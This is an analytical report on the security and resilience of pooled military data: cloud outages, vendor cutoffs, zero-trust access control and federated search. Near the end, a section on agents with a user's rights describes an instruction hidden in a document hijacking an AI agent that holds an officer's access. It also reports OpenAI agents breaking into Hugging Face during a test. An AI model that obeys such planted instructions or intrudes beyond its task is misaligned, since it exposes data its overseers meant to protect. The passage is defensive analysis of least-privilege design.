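Cloud companies try to protect customers from this kind of accident by dividing each region into availability zones, separate data centers that can take over from one another, so a fire in one should not affect the next. Early on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another had damaged infrastructure near a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banks and payment services were among the customers that lost service.

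TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes took out two of the three zones in the Emirates, so plans that relied on one zone replacing another failed. Customers were responsible for arranging their own copies in other regions. A fire or burst pipe is unlikely to affect more than one zone, even when the zones are a short drive apart, but a war can damage several. Later that month, drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again, and the company helped customers move their work elsewhere, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

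These were commercial data centers, and it is unclear how much the attacks affected any armed force. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude, but that the military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations.

### Ukraine's data abroad

Ukraine's experience is the strongest argument for using large cloud providers in wartime. Ukrainian law kept government data out of the public cloud until parliament changed it in February 2022, about a week before the Russian invasion. Ministries then began sending their records out of the country. Amazon brought in suitcase-sized storage devices, which officials filled and sent abroad, and by that summer the company said its cloud held more than 10 petabytes of Ukrainian data. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that one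 of Russia's early cruise missile attacks had targeted a government data center, and that the state kept working because its data was already in data centers across Europe.

Much of this material was civilian, including land and tax records. But in 2023 the government also approved hosting parts of Delta, the armed forces' shared battlefield map, on servers abroad to protect them from missiles.

The companies that describe this success sell cloud services, so their accounts deserve some caution, but their main point is hard to dispute. Russia could destroy a building in Kyiv, but it could not bomb a data center in Ireland without attacking an EU member and NATO partner. An agency that kept its data in its own small server room had no such protection. The Gulf strikes don't contradict this, because the protection came from storing data outside the war zone, and Amazon's customers in the Emirates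 had stored theirs inside it.

Moving data abroad created other dependencies. Ukrainian officials needed working cables or satellite links to reach their records, and they relied on foreign companies that were providing much of the service for free. An army in the field may lose its connection long before anyone attacks its data center.

### Faults with a shared cause

On October 20, 2025, Amazon had an outage that began in northern Virginia without any physical damage. Two automatic programs that update the region's internet directory interfered with each other and left the entry for an important database blank, so other software could not find the database. Engineers corrected the entry in about three hours, but the services that depended on it took most of the day to recover. Customers in other parts of the world also had trouble because some shared functions, including changes to user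 permissions, ran through Virginia.

Three days later, Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority (2025) announced that it had recovered from a "global cloud infrastructure disruption" that affected a few government systems. The timing suggests this was the same outage. If so, a fault in Virginia interrupted government work in Bahrain less than five months before a drone did. Keeping a copy of the data in a second country might not have prevented the first interruption if both copies relied on Virginia for permissions.

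Separate silos can also fail together if they run the same software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at unconnected airlines and hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. A force with 100 separate silos, all running CrowdStrike's software on Windows, could have lost all of them that morning.

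### Advana under strain

Delays on a shared platform grow slowly at first, then sharply as the system nears capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, a request that takes one second on an idle system takes an average of two seconds when the system is 50 percent busy, ten seconds at 90 percent, and 100 seconds at 99 percent. A platform that responds quickly in peacetime may therefore become unusable when every headquarters sends queries at once in a crisis.

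In 2025, current and former officials told Defense One that the Advana platform already could not meet demand and would suffer a kind of collapse without upgrades. One of them said the Pentagon had cut contracted staff by 80 percent. A person familiar with the contracts attributed the reductions to normal transitions between contracts, and the department called claims of dysfunction "unfounded." The remaining staff still had a lot of work, since approving a single new data source to help train an AI system could take months of security checks.

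No collapse became public, and the department restructured the program in January 2026. But the warnings describe a weakness missing from the availability table. Logistics staff had built Advana into war games, and the Joint Staff used it to plan for large-scale conflict, so a decision about consultants' contracts could affect how well the military moved ammunition.

The commanders' return to keeping their own data set the department back, because nobody else could see current figures. It was still sensible insurance for the units, since their private copies might have been the only ones people could open if Advana had failed. But nobody planned these copies, so the units that had cooperated least would have had the best fallback.

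### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, kept a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, mostly on servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 the company said it had found evidence that supported parts of the report and had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. It continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

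Sources in the unit told the *Guardian* that the archive had helped prevent deadly attacks on Israelis. The Israeli military had said its work with Microsoft followed legally supervised agreements. After the cutoff, an Israeli official said it had not damaged the military's operational capabilities. The unit had some warning. According to the *Guardian*, it moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted.

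Microsoft said it had not looked at the unit's data and had relied on its own business records. Encryption therefore would not have protected the unit from losing the service, although it is one of the main defenses against theft. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to files even if the provider cannot read them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government ended the service. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts, and in late February Anthropic refused. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion.

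The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier able to change a model's weights and safeguards. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch.'" It also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

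The courts have disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim." In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives did not matter under that law. The dissenting judge thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

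The majority also pointed out that the absence of a kill switch does not settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training. A model whose weights are on government servers could keep running if its supplier left, but it would get no corrections or improvements and would soon be out of date, because the field changes every month.

Replacing Claude took more than half a year. Vincent reported that about a week after the 180 days had run out, a tenth of the classified work had yet to move, though Michael said the work on Maven had moved months earlier. A month later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Michael and Sankar both have reasons to make the change sound easy. Toh and Mullins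 (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubted in late October that the military was free of Claude, but the reports of difficulty they cite date from March.

The Pentagon could still use Claude while it looked for substitutes. If a supplier had cut off service on the first day of a war, the Pentagon would have started the same migration with nothing running.

### What more models on GenAI.mil would protect against

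Michael concluded from the dispute that it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it. GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work, opened with only Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An official said the department wanted to avoid depending on any one AI vendor.

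| What goes wrong | Do three models help? |
|---|---|
| A supplier leaves, or the Pentagon drops it | Yes, once users have rebuilt their tools |
| One model falls behind its rivals | Yes |
| One model has a backdoor | Partly, if somebody compares the answers |
| The portal or its login system fails | No |
| The data that users need is missing or false | No |

All three models are approved for the same level of sensitive unclassified data, and users reach them through the same website. If each model were available 99 percent of the time and failed independently, at least one would almost always be working. But if the website were available 99.5 percent of the time, users would still lose access to all three for about 44 hours a year.

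Switching models also takes effort. ChatGPT's military version lets staff build custom assistants for tasks such as filling out travel forms. An office that has built 50 of them would have to recreate and test them on Gemini. Having a choice of models protects the office only if staff have tried the alternative before they need it.

Sankar said people who build applications on Maven can choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Open-weight models give a force unusual protection because it can keep its own copy, which no supplier can take back. But Palantir owns Maven itself and licenses it to the military, as Toh and Mullins point out. Maven also gives users access to much of the military's catalog of data sources, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). If the Pentagon fell out with Palantir, a choice of models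 inside Maven would be of little use.

In 2022 the Pentagon awarded a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion jointly to Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Having four suppliers helps a program only if it can run on more than one of them. Toh and Mullins cite a Navy cloud environment that could not be moved off Microsoft's Azure without being rebuilt.

### Preparing for an outage

A backup is useful only if it survives whatever destroys the original. It should be stored where the same fire or missile cannot reach it, and no administrator who can delete the original should have access to it. At least one copy of the most important data should be offline. Each copy is also another thing to steal, so the force should encrypt it and keep the key somewhere else.

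Restoring a store as large as Advana, which holds 65.7 petabytes, would take about 61 days over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, even if nothing went wrong. Fuel and ammunition figures for one theater might fit in a few terabytes and load in minutes. Commanders therefore need to decide beforehand which data to restore first, as the South Korean government had done by sorting its systems into grades.

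A second supplier costs money every year and may never be needed, while the saving from dropping it is easy to see. Keeping only the most urgent applications ready to run on another company's servers costs less. Contracts can also require a supplier to give notice before ending service and to help move applications elsewhere, but they cannot guarantee that the service will survive a change in the law.

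Portable formats make every other precaution easier. The 2021 data decrees directed components to store data independently of particular software. A program office can test whether it complies by exporting its records and loading them into a competing vendor's product. The export should include the access labels, because a copy without them is either open to everyone or too dangerous for anyone to use.

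Units also need to keep working when they can't reach the platform. A brigade can keep yesterday's stock figures on its own server and update them by hand, but brigades working from old figures can claim the same supplies. Suppose two brigades lose their connection, both see 940 shells at the depot, and each plans to draw 600. Together they have committed 1,200 shells, and neither will learn of the shortfall until the trucks arrive. Planners can avoid this by giving each brigade a fixed allotment of 470 shells that applies whenever the network is down.

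Only a rehearsal will show whether the backup plans work. A headquarters can switch off its access to the platform on an ordinary working day, then time how long staff take to find the backup, restore the urgent data and issue a correct supply order. The first attempt may well fail because someone stored the decryption key, the telephone list or the inventory of systems on the platform, which staff can no longer reach.

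## What zero trust can and cannot restore

Specific checks would have limited the OPM and Microsoft thefts, but investigators could name those checks only afterward. Zero trust is a security design that tries to build such checks in everywhere beforehand. It checks every request for data and does not trust a user or device just because of its place on the network. If it works, a military could pool its data and still have much of the protection of keeping it in silos.

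The standard description of zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the standards agency NIST. It compares older network security to an airport, where passengers who have passed the checkpoint mix freely with staff and crew, and everyone in the departure area is treated as trusted. Likewise, an intruder who gets onto a traditional network with a stolen password can often move from one system to the next. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each file or database, and designers assume that an intruder is already inside.

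John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" at the research company Forrester, but the Pentagon and DISA had already published a similar plan called "black core." NIST describes zero trust as a set of principles and expects most organizations to run it alongside their older defenses for some time. A military therefore can't buy it as a finished product, and it is hard to say when the work is complete.

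### How the system decides

A policy enforcement point is a gate between the user and the data. It opens or closes the connection on commands from a policy decision point, which consists of an engine and an administrator program. The engine decides whether to allow access and logs each decision, and the administrator program sends the resulting command to the gate. These components communicate over a control plane that ordinary users cannot reach.

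The engine combines several kinds of information, or signals. The identity system supplies the user's name, role and privileges. Monitoring software reports whether the device has current security updates and whether it is running anything unapproved. Other signals include warnings about new attacks, logs of recent activity, and the data owners' rules.

Some policy engines require a request to meet every condition, while others add up a score and compare it with a threshold. A score is useful for weighing doubts, such as a login at an odd hour, but it protects a compartment poorly because a well-maintained laptop might make up for a missing clearance. A force could require the right clearance and compartment access every time and use a score only for the remaining doubts.

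Engines also differ in whether they use earlier requests to evaluate new ones. NIST gives the example of a personnel clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the clerk suddenly opens more than 100, an engine that tracks recent requests can raise an alarm, while one that evaluates each request separately would approve them all.

### One request, step by step

Attribute-based access control grants or refuses access by comparing labels on the data with facts about the user, the device and the purpose. Suppose a major planning ammunition deliveries for an exercise requests a depot's record from a shared database. The record contains the number of shells, the next delivery date and the location of a secret reserve bunker.

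| What the engine checks | What the data requires | What the major has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Secret | Secret | Pass |
| Task | Ammunition planning | Assigned to it until June 30 | Pass |
| Device | Managed by the force, updated within 30 days | Updated nine days ago | Pass |
| Compartment, for the bunker's location only | Name on the bunker list | Not on the list | Fail |

For each field in the record, the rule is

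allow = (*L*ᵤ ≥ *L*ᵈ) and (*K*ᵈ ⊆ *K*ᵤ) and (task permitted) and (device healthy)

where *L*ᵤ is the user's clearance level, *L*ᵈ is the classification of the data, and *K*ᵤ and *K*ᵈ are their sets of compartments. The symbol ⊆ means that the user must belong to every compartment on the data's label. The first two conditions are Bell and LaPadula's reading rule. The third is a rough version of need-to-know, and the fourth has no equivalent in the world of paper.

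The gate opens a connection for this session, and the major sees the shells and the delivery date. The system should leave out the bunker field, since a blank marked "restricted" would reveal that the depot has hidden information. The log records who asked, from which device, what the system showed and which rule allowed it.

The engine keeps checking after it approves a request. If monitoring software finds an unknown program on the laptop 40 minutes later, the engine can withdraw its approval, and the gate closes the connection. On July 1 the same request will fail because the major's assignment will have ended, even though the major's clearance hasn't changed.

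### Compartments inside a shared store

The same method could protect the ten secret weapons programs whose 200 staff moved their files into one store. Each record and each employee's account would carry the name of its program, so someone who stole one password could usually read only one program's files, as before the move.

In some ways zero trust is better than a set of silos. A silo usually gives a person access to everything in it or nothing, while a label can control access to a single field. An engineer can join a second program for a week and lose access automatically afterward. The central log can also show that one account has been trying to get into all ten programs.

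Limiting each person's access to the data their task requires might have kept Manning out of most of the diplomatic cables and Teixeira out of the intelligence stored on the computers he maintained. It would not have stopped Ames, whose job required access to the secrets he sold.

These benefits depend on where the gates are placed. Some old databases cannot communicate with a gate of their own, so NIST describes an arrangement with one gate in front of a whole data center. It warns that this may not protect each resource individually and may let users see resources they have no right to see. If a force puts a modern gate in front of a shared store but leaves the inside open, anyone who gets through the gate can still move freely among the data.

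### The Pentagon's deadline

The Pentagon adopted a zero-trust strategy in 2022. It lists 152 activities, of which 91 make up the "target level," the minimum that every component must reach. The deadline is September 30, 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2024). David McKeown, then the department's cybersecurity chief, called it his "number one project."

The U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* reported that the department had completed 14 percent of the target activities across its 58 components by February 2025. Colonel Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the Pentagon's zero-trust office, noted that 31 months remained. The first 14 percent had taken a little over two years, so the department would have to work about five times as fast to finish the rest in time. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because many activities need long preparation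 at the start and could finish together.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025) named identity management and data tagging as the difficult parts. Attribute-based access control cannot work without them, because it grants access by comparing the user's attributes with the data's tags.

No newer figure for the whole department appears to be public, although the deadline is less than ten months away. Reports from individual programs are mixed. *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) describes an AI tool that an Army software center presented in June 2026 and says greatly speeds up the transition. The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* reports governance bottlenecks and "undefined criteria for completion." If components can't tell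 when an activity is complete, the percentage of activities completed is a poor measure of progress.

The most worrying sign is probably that the new identity system still has no prototype. DISA has until September 2027 to provide it for the department's networks up to the Secret level. According to Mitchell's summary of the agency's notice, fragmented directories and old authorization methods prevent the present system from evaluating users' attributes dynamically. The major's request requires this kind of evaluation.

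Civilian agencies have had trouble too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed 22 of them in *Cybersecurity* (2026). Almost all had zero-trust plans, but only five had fully addressed selected federal guidance by August 2026. Officials blamed limited staff and money, among other things. The study did not cover the Pentagon, which has more money but also many more systems to convert.

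Meeting the deadline would not guarantee that the controls work. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs DISA and is responsible for defending the secret-level network SIPRNet, told a conference in November that giving a combatant command something as complex as a zero-trust environment without training people to run it, and expecting the right data to reach the right place, "is a dream" (Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). DISA is developing the training while it builds the network.

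### A battlefield network without inner walls

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control program, or NGC2, started far from this ideal. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders so they can work from the same live data. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril, which makes drones and military software, a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril said that eight weeks later it had a version working in a battlefield test.

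On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official in charge of authorizing the prototype, described its security in an internal memo. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* reports three main findings:

- Any authorized user could reach all applications and data, whatever the user's clearance or need for the information.
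- The system did not log what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that somebody still had to assess.

These problems make each other worse. An intruder who entered through a flawed application might have reached everything on the platform, and without a log, investigators could not have worked out what the intruder had read. Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy would gain lasting, undetectable access.

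The memo also gave a reason. Chiulli wrote that "there seems to be a rush to get capabilities into the system" without the oversight to match, according to Pomerleau in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Later that month, Anduril published an account of a live-fire exercise in which soldiers using its system fired howitzers within seconds while a crew with older equipment struggled with delays. The rush is understandable because faster firing is easy to see at a demonstration, while the access controls that keep a private out of a colonel's files are not.

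Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had dealt with the concerns as a normal part of development. Palantir said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the service work with the developer to sort and reduce the risks (Collins, 2025).

These replies don't contradict the memo. It described an early prototype, and such reviews are meant to find faults. Palantir's statement is about its own product, while Chiulli's main complaint was about what users could access across the whole system. But the Army has not published a second assessment, so outsiders have to rely on the people who build and run NGC2 for evidence that the fixes worked.

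In October 2025, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, a senior Army network official, told reporters that the Army wanted attribute-based access control but was still asking, "How do we tag, and label that data." He was discussing NGC2 and the Army's wider move to pooled data, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*.

### What the Army changed

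By August 2026, the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 companies. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes several improvements that officials showed or explained to reporters during a large exercise in the Mojave Desert.

| Finding in September 2025 | What officials described in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Any user could open everything | One login with several security controls behind it, but no details on who can open what |
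| No log of users' actions | Monitoring of applications, but no details on logs of users' actions |
| Outside applications not assessed | Code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before an application goes in, then continuous scanning |

The third problem has the clearest answer. In one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. This is useful evidence that the Army can contain a suspicious program, but not that the system would stop an authorized user from reading another unit's secrets.

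In June the Army chose a common data layer for the two divisions that were testing rival versions of NGC2. Anduril leads the work, using its own Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry, and Raft supplies the registries of available data and services. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), the decision drew on ten months of exercises, including one with simulated cyber and electronic attacks. The announcement does not describe the access rules. A common layer could let the Army write those rules once and enforce them in every division, but a mistake would also reach every division.

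GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) is mainly about NGC2's schedule and cost, so it cannot confirm that the security fixes worked. According to GAO, Army evaluators reported progress across the whole system after an exercise in January and February 2026, but the exercise had not tested the communications links at their limits. The evaluators planned to test later how the data layer works with the cloud over poor connections, and to review the system's vulnerabilities.

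GAO also found that the Army had no lifetime cost estimate for NGC2 and no detailed schedule for meeting its goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. These gaps matter for security because labels, access rules and user accounts need maintenance every year. The Army has meanwhile declared the system ready for wider use and aims to equip two or three divisions a year, according to ExecutiveGov.

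The faults in the 2025 prototype were failures of execution. A developer can still write access rules and keep logs when data is pooled, and the Army has apparently fixed at least some of the faults. Zero trust also has weaknesses that would remain even if every component met the Pentagon's target on time.

### Missing and wrong labels

The policy engine cannot identify a Secret document unless somebody has labeled it. It can either block everyone from an unlabeled record or let everyone see it. Blocking access protects any secrets in the record but may hide a warning that a commander needs. A force with millions of old, unlabeled files will feel strong pressure to allow access, especially during a crisis.

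Information about users can also be wrong, for instance when someone changes jobs and nobody updates the directory. Suppose each access decision depends on ten pieces of information about the user, the device and the data, and each is correct 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten are correct about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰), so about one decision in ten rests on at least one error. Many of those errors would not change the outcome, but on a busy platform the rest would soon produce many wrong decisions.

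More detailed rules allow tighter control but need more labels. Labeling each field in a million 12-field records takes 12 million labels, and the correct label can change. A brigade's destination may be secret on Monday and public by Friday. If the store copies labels from the source systems, someone who breaks into a depot's computer could lower a record's classification and wait for the store to share it.

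The Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), the Air Force system in the Pentagon's October 2026 trial, could help with some of this. Hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions, such as whether a new missile's range is Secret. Everyone who later writes about the missile has to follow that decision, so correcting one entry in a common reference could correct thousands of labels. A mistake by ACME would spread just as widely. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models the trial would use or whether it had concerns about using AI for this work.

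Wallin, the defense researcher who commented on the trial, noted that overclassification can keep information from allies who need it, but that faster sharing could send more information to partners with weak cybersecurity, where an enemy might steal it without accessing an American system. Access checks on a US data store cannot protect copies that have left it.

Mislabeling is largely a failure of execution, because better staffing and software can reduce it. But officials also sometimes disagree about what is sensitive, and a new weapon or a change in the war can make a once-correct label wrong.

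### People who can change the rules

Zero trust checks the major's request against a set of rules, but someone has to be able to change those rules. An administrator can add the major to the bunker list without breaking into anything. The system then grants the request and logs it as permitted, exactly as designed. Most of Advana's 29 privileged users lacked proper paperwork for their access, which shows that a force may not know exactly who should have this power.

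In late November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. Cloud One runs scores of applications on servers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. One application collates air defense radar data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations (Stone and Satter, 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*).

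DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026), citing Reuters, says the hackers reached the platform's control plane. They had entered earlier in the year, but the Air Force found them only during an upgrade in the autumn. The Associated Press reported that they had not compromised any classified or mission-critical systems. It is not publicly known who they were, what information they saw or whether they copied any of it. The Air Force said it does not comment on the security of specific systems.

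If one control plane manages all the applications, Cloud One's four suppliers are not four separate barriers. But the public facts don't show how far this intruder could have gone or which zero-trust controls Cloud One had. In *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, Bernstein (2026) reports experts' view that the breach shows zero trust is a moving target rather than a finished state.

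Taking several months to discover the intrusion looks like a failure of execution. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer until 2021, told DefenseScoop that the service should be able to detect such an intrusion "in minutes, let alone days." He is not a neutral witness, since he has long criticized the service for not keeping up with his security requirements for the platform, but several months is slow even by a much looser standard than his.

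No design can eliminate the power to change the rules, because a system whose rules nobody could change would soon be useless. A force can make abuse harder by requiring two people to approve each change and by sending the log to a separate system that neither controls. It can also prevent the person who writes the rules from deciding who belongs to which compartment. In its notice, DISA acknowledges that the current identity system has trouble keeping incompatible roles apart.

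If ten programs keep their data in separate silos, a corrupt administrator in one has no power over the other nine. A military could recreate this separation inside a shared store by giving the most sensitive compartments their own administrators, encryption keys and policy decision points. That would bring back much of the cost of separate systems, so it makes sense only for a small share of the data.

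### One place to fool, and one place to fail

The policy engine relies on the identity system, so it could accept forged tokens, as Microsoft's mail service did when it was hacked. NIST says that a user's credentials are not enough to authenticate a device, so a system that also required proof from a registered government laptop might have blocked the hackers. That proof would have to depend on a different key, stored somewhere else.

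Checking every request also means that people cannot work when the checking system is down. NIST warns that the decision and enforcement points become key parts of every business process, and that delays in reaching them hold up work. If 100,000 users each make 200 requests a day, the system makes 20 million decisions, and an error rate of one in a million would still produce 20 wrong decisions a day. Some would block people with a legitimate need, and others would admit people who should be kept out.

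Speed is already a problem. The tool that lets Pentagon users reach systems outside their own service produces "severe latency," according to the DISA notice that Mitchell describes. A person opening one file may tolerate a half-second delay, but an AI assistant that checks 50 documents one after another would take 25 seconds before it began to answer. Engineers can save time by reusing recent access decisions, but then a user whose access has just ended may keep it a little longer.

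Duplicate equipment and good engineering can make outages rare, so most outages are failures of execution. But dependence on a single system is part of the design. A force that replaces many separate access controls with one very good one has to keep it working at all times, including while an enemy is trying to break it.

### Facts that pass one by one

An engine that takes earlier requests into account can slightly reduce the aggregation problem. If one officer opens all the files that point to the Arctic deployment in a single afternoon, the engine might require a reason. But it has the same weakness as a program that checks an assistant's answers, because somebody has to specify in advance what it should look for.

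ACME could make this harder if it speeds up declassification. Wallin warned that an adversary might piece together a secret from separately declassified facts. Access controls can't help once the documents are released, because the adversary can read them without making a request to any military system. Zero trust is limited in principle here because it compares each request with a label, and the combined secret has no label.

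### Agents with a user's rights

An AI agent working for an officer often logs in with the officer's own access rights. The officer may have permission to read 50,000 documents and open perhaps 30 in a day, while the agent can open all of them in an afternoon. If an instruction hidden in one of those documents takes over the agent, its requests will still come from an approved user on an approved device with a valid task.

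The usual warning signs also become less useful. An engine can flag a personnel clerk who opens 100 records instead of 30, but an agent that prepares staffing reports may open thousands every day. The engine would need a separate baseline for each agent, and the baseline would change whenever someone changed the agent's job or replaced its model.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. Stanton called the incident "eye-opening" but told Harper that the defenses are the same whether or not an AI system's intrusion is intentional. That is probably true for an outside system trying to get in, but an agent that the force has installed is already inside the network, so the defender also has to limit what it can do there.

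A better arrangement is to give each agent its own identity and only the rights that both its user and its task allow. If the officer asks for a summary of fuel deliveries, the agent could get access to 40 fuel records for one hour, without permission to send messages. A hijacked agent could then misuse 40 records instead of 50,000. NIST already treats programs as subjects that need their own checks, so giving agents too much access is a failure to apply zero trust properly. But an agent that may look for anything relevant needs broad access, and narrow rights would make it worse at the job the force wanted to pool its data for.

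### Soldiers on weak connections

Soldiers under fire can't always reach the decision point that approves access. During the August desert exercise, connection problems temporarily cut some troops off from parts of NGC2. Others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. An earlier version of the software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, until commanders pressed the companies for a single login.

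A tablet can store a permission and use it while the connection is down, but someone has to decide how long the permission lasts. If it expires after five minutes, an enemy can take away a platoon's map by jamming the radio, but if it lasts for eight hours, an enemy who captures an unlocked tablet may be able to read it for the rest of the day. The force can reduce the risk by storing only local data on the tablet and erasing that data after several failed logins, but it cannot revoke a permission on a device it cannot reach. Better radios make this problem less frequent but do not eliminate it.

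Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Pimentel, who works on a Marine Corps project for sharing battlefield data, acknowledged that bringing zero trust to units in the field is difficult. He also argued that a force can gain security from speed, saying that resilience "may just mean I'm moving faster than you" (GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Shifts to Data-Centric Security to Boost Resilience*). That argument is reasonable for a target's position, which may be worthless to a thief an hour later, but not for war plans or the names of agents, which stay valuable for years.

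Stanton, the general responsible for defending the shared network, would let a corps commander take risks with data inside the corps but not pass those risks on to everyone else. Data going back to SIPRNet, the wider secret-level network, would have to cross a security device first, because he will not let in a commander's "dirty data." The corps could keep working under looser rules when its connection fails, and an intruder there would still face a barrier to reaching the wider network.

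## Training and searching without moving the data

A force can also leave its data with the units that own it. The units then exchange questions, answers or the results of training, and an intruder who breaks into one unit's system finds mainly that unit's records. But an attacker can still learn from what the units exchange, or tamper with it.

### Sending questions to the owners

In federated search, owners keep their records in place and share a catalog that describes them. Suppose a planner wants to know how many artillery shells are within a day's drive of a port. The search service uses the catalog to find five depots with relevant records and sends each one the question. Each depot's system applies its own access rules, then returns a number or denies the request. The service adds up the numbers for the planner.

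A data mesh is a way of organizing people so that data can be used without being moved. Zhamak Dehghani, a software consultant, proposed it in 2019. The team that knows a set of data best publishes it like a product, with a description, a fixed format and someone responsible for its quality, while a central team sets common standards. The US Army based its Unified Data Reference Architecture on similar principles, and Hegseth's order for federated catalogs fits them too. The best-established example is X-Road, a civilian exchange that Estonian agencies have used since 2001 to query each other's databases. X-Road signs and logs each message, and each agency decides who may request which of its data.

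An intruder who takes over the search service cannot simply copy the depots' databases. If each depot limits an outside account to 1,000 records a day, copying a million of its records through one account would take almost three years. A central administrator cannot lift that limit, because the depot sets it.

The drawback is that the planner gets slower and less complete answers. The service has to wait for the slowest depot, and if one depot's server is down, the total will be too low. The service could list the depots that didn't answer, but if one of them is a secret reserve, the list would reveal that it exists. Federated search also leaves every badly maintained server in place, so neglected small silos remain easy to break into.

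The catalog also needs protection. An entry might show that an engineering unit holds tunnel surveys of a certain valley and has updated them daily since March. Someone who reads only the entry learns where the force may be planning an operation and roughly when the planning began. Owners can hide such entries or make them vague, but then an analyst may never find out that the surveys exist, which was the problem in the al Hazmi case.

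Questions can also reveal secrets. If a planner asks ten agencies about the depth of one harbor, a spy in any of the ten can guess that the force is interested in the harbor. With a single shared store, the question would appear in only one set of logs.

### Averaging what each site has learned

Federated search is good for looking things up, but training a model to learn patterns from thousands of records requires a different method. In federated learning, several sites train one model without sharing their raw data. A server sends every site the same model, and each site trains its copy on its own records and sends back the changed weights. The server averages these weights into a new shared model, which it sends out for the next round.

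The usual method gives more influence to sites with more data, as Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) explain in *Federated Art Chase*, a tutorial with experiments. For each weight in the model, the server calculates

*w*(new) = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × *w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the weight's value after training at site *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of training examples at that site, and *n* is the total for all sites. Suppose three sites train a model to predict equipment failures.

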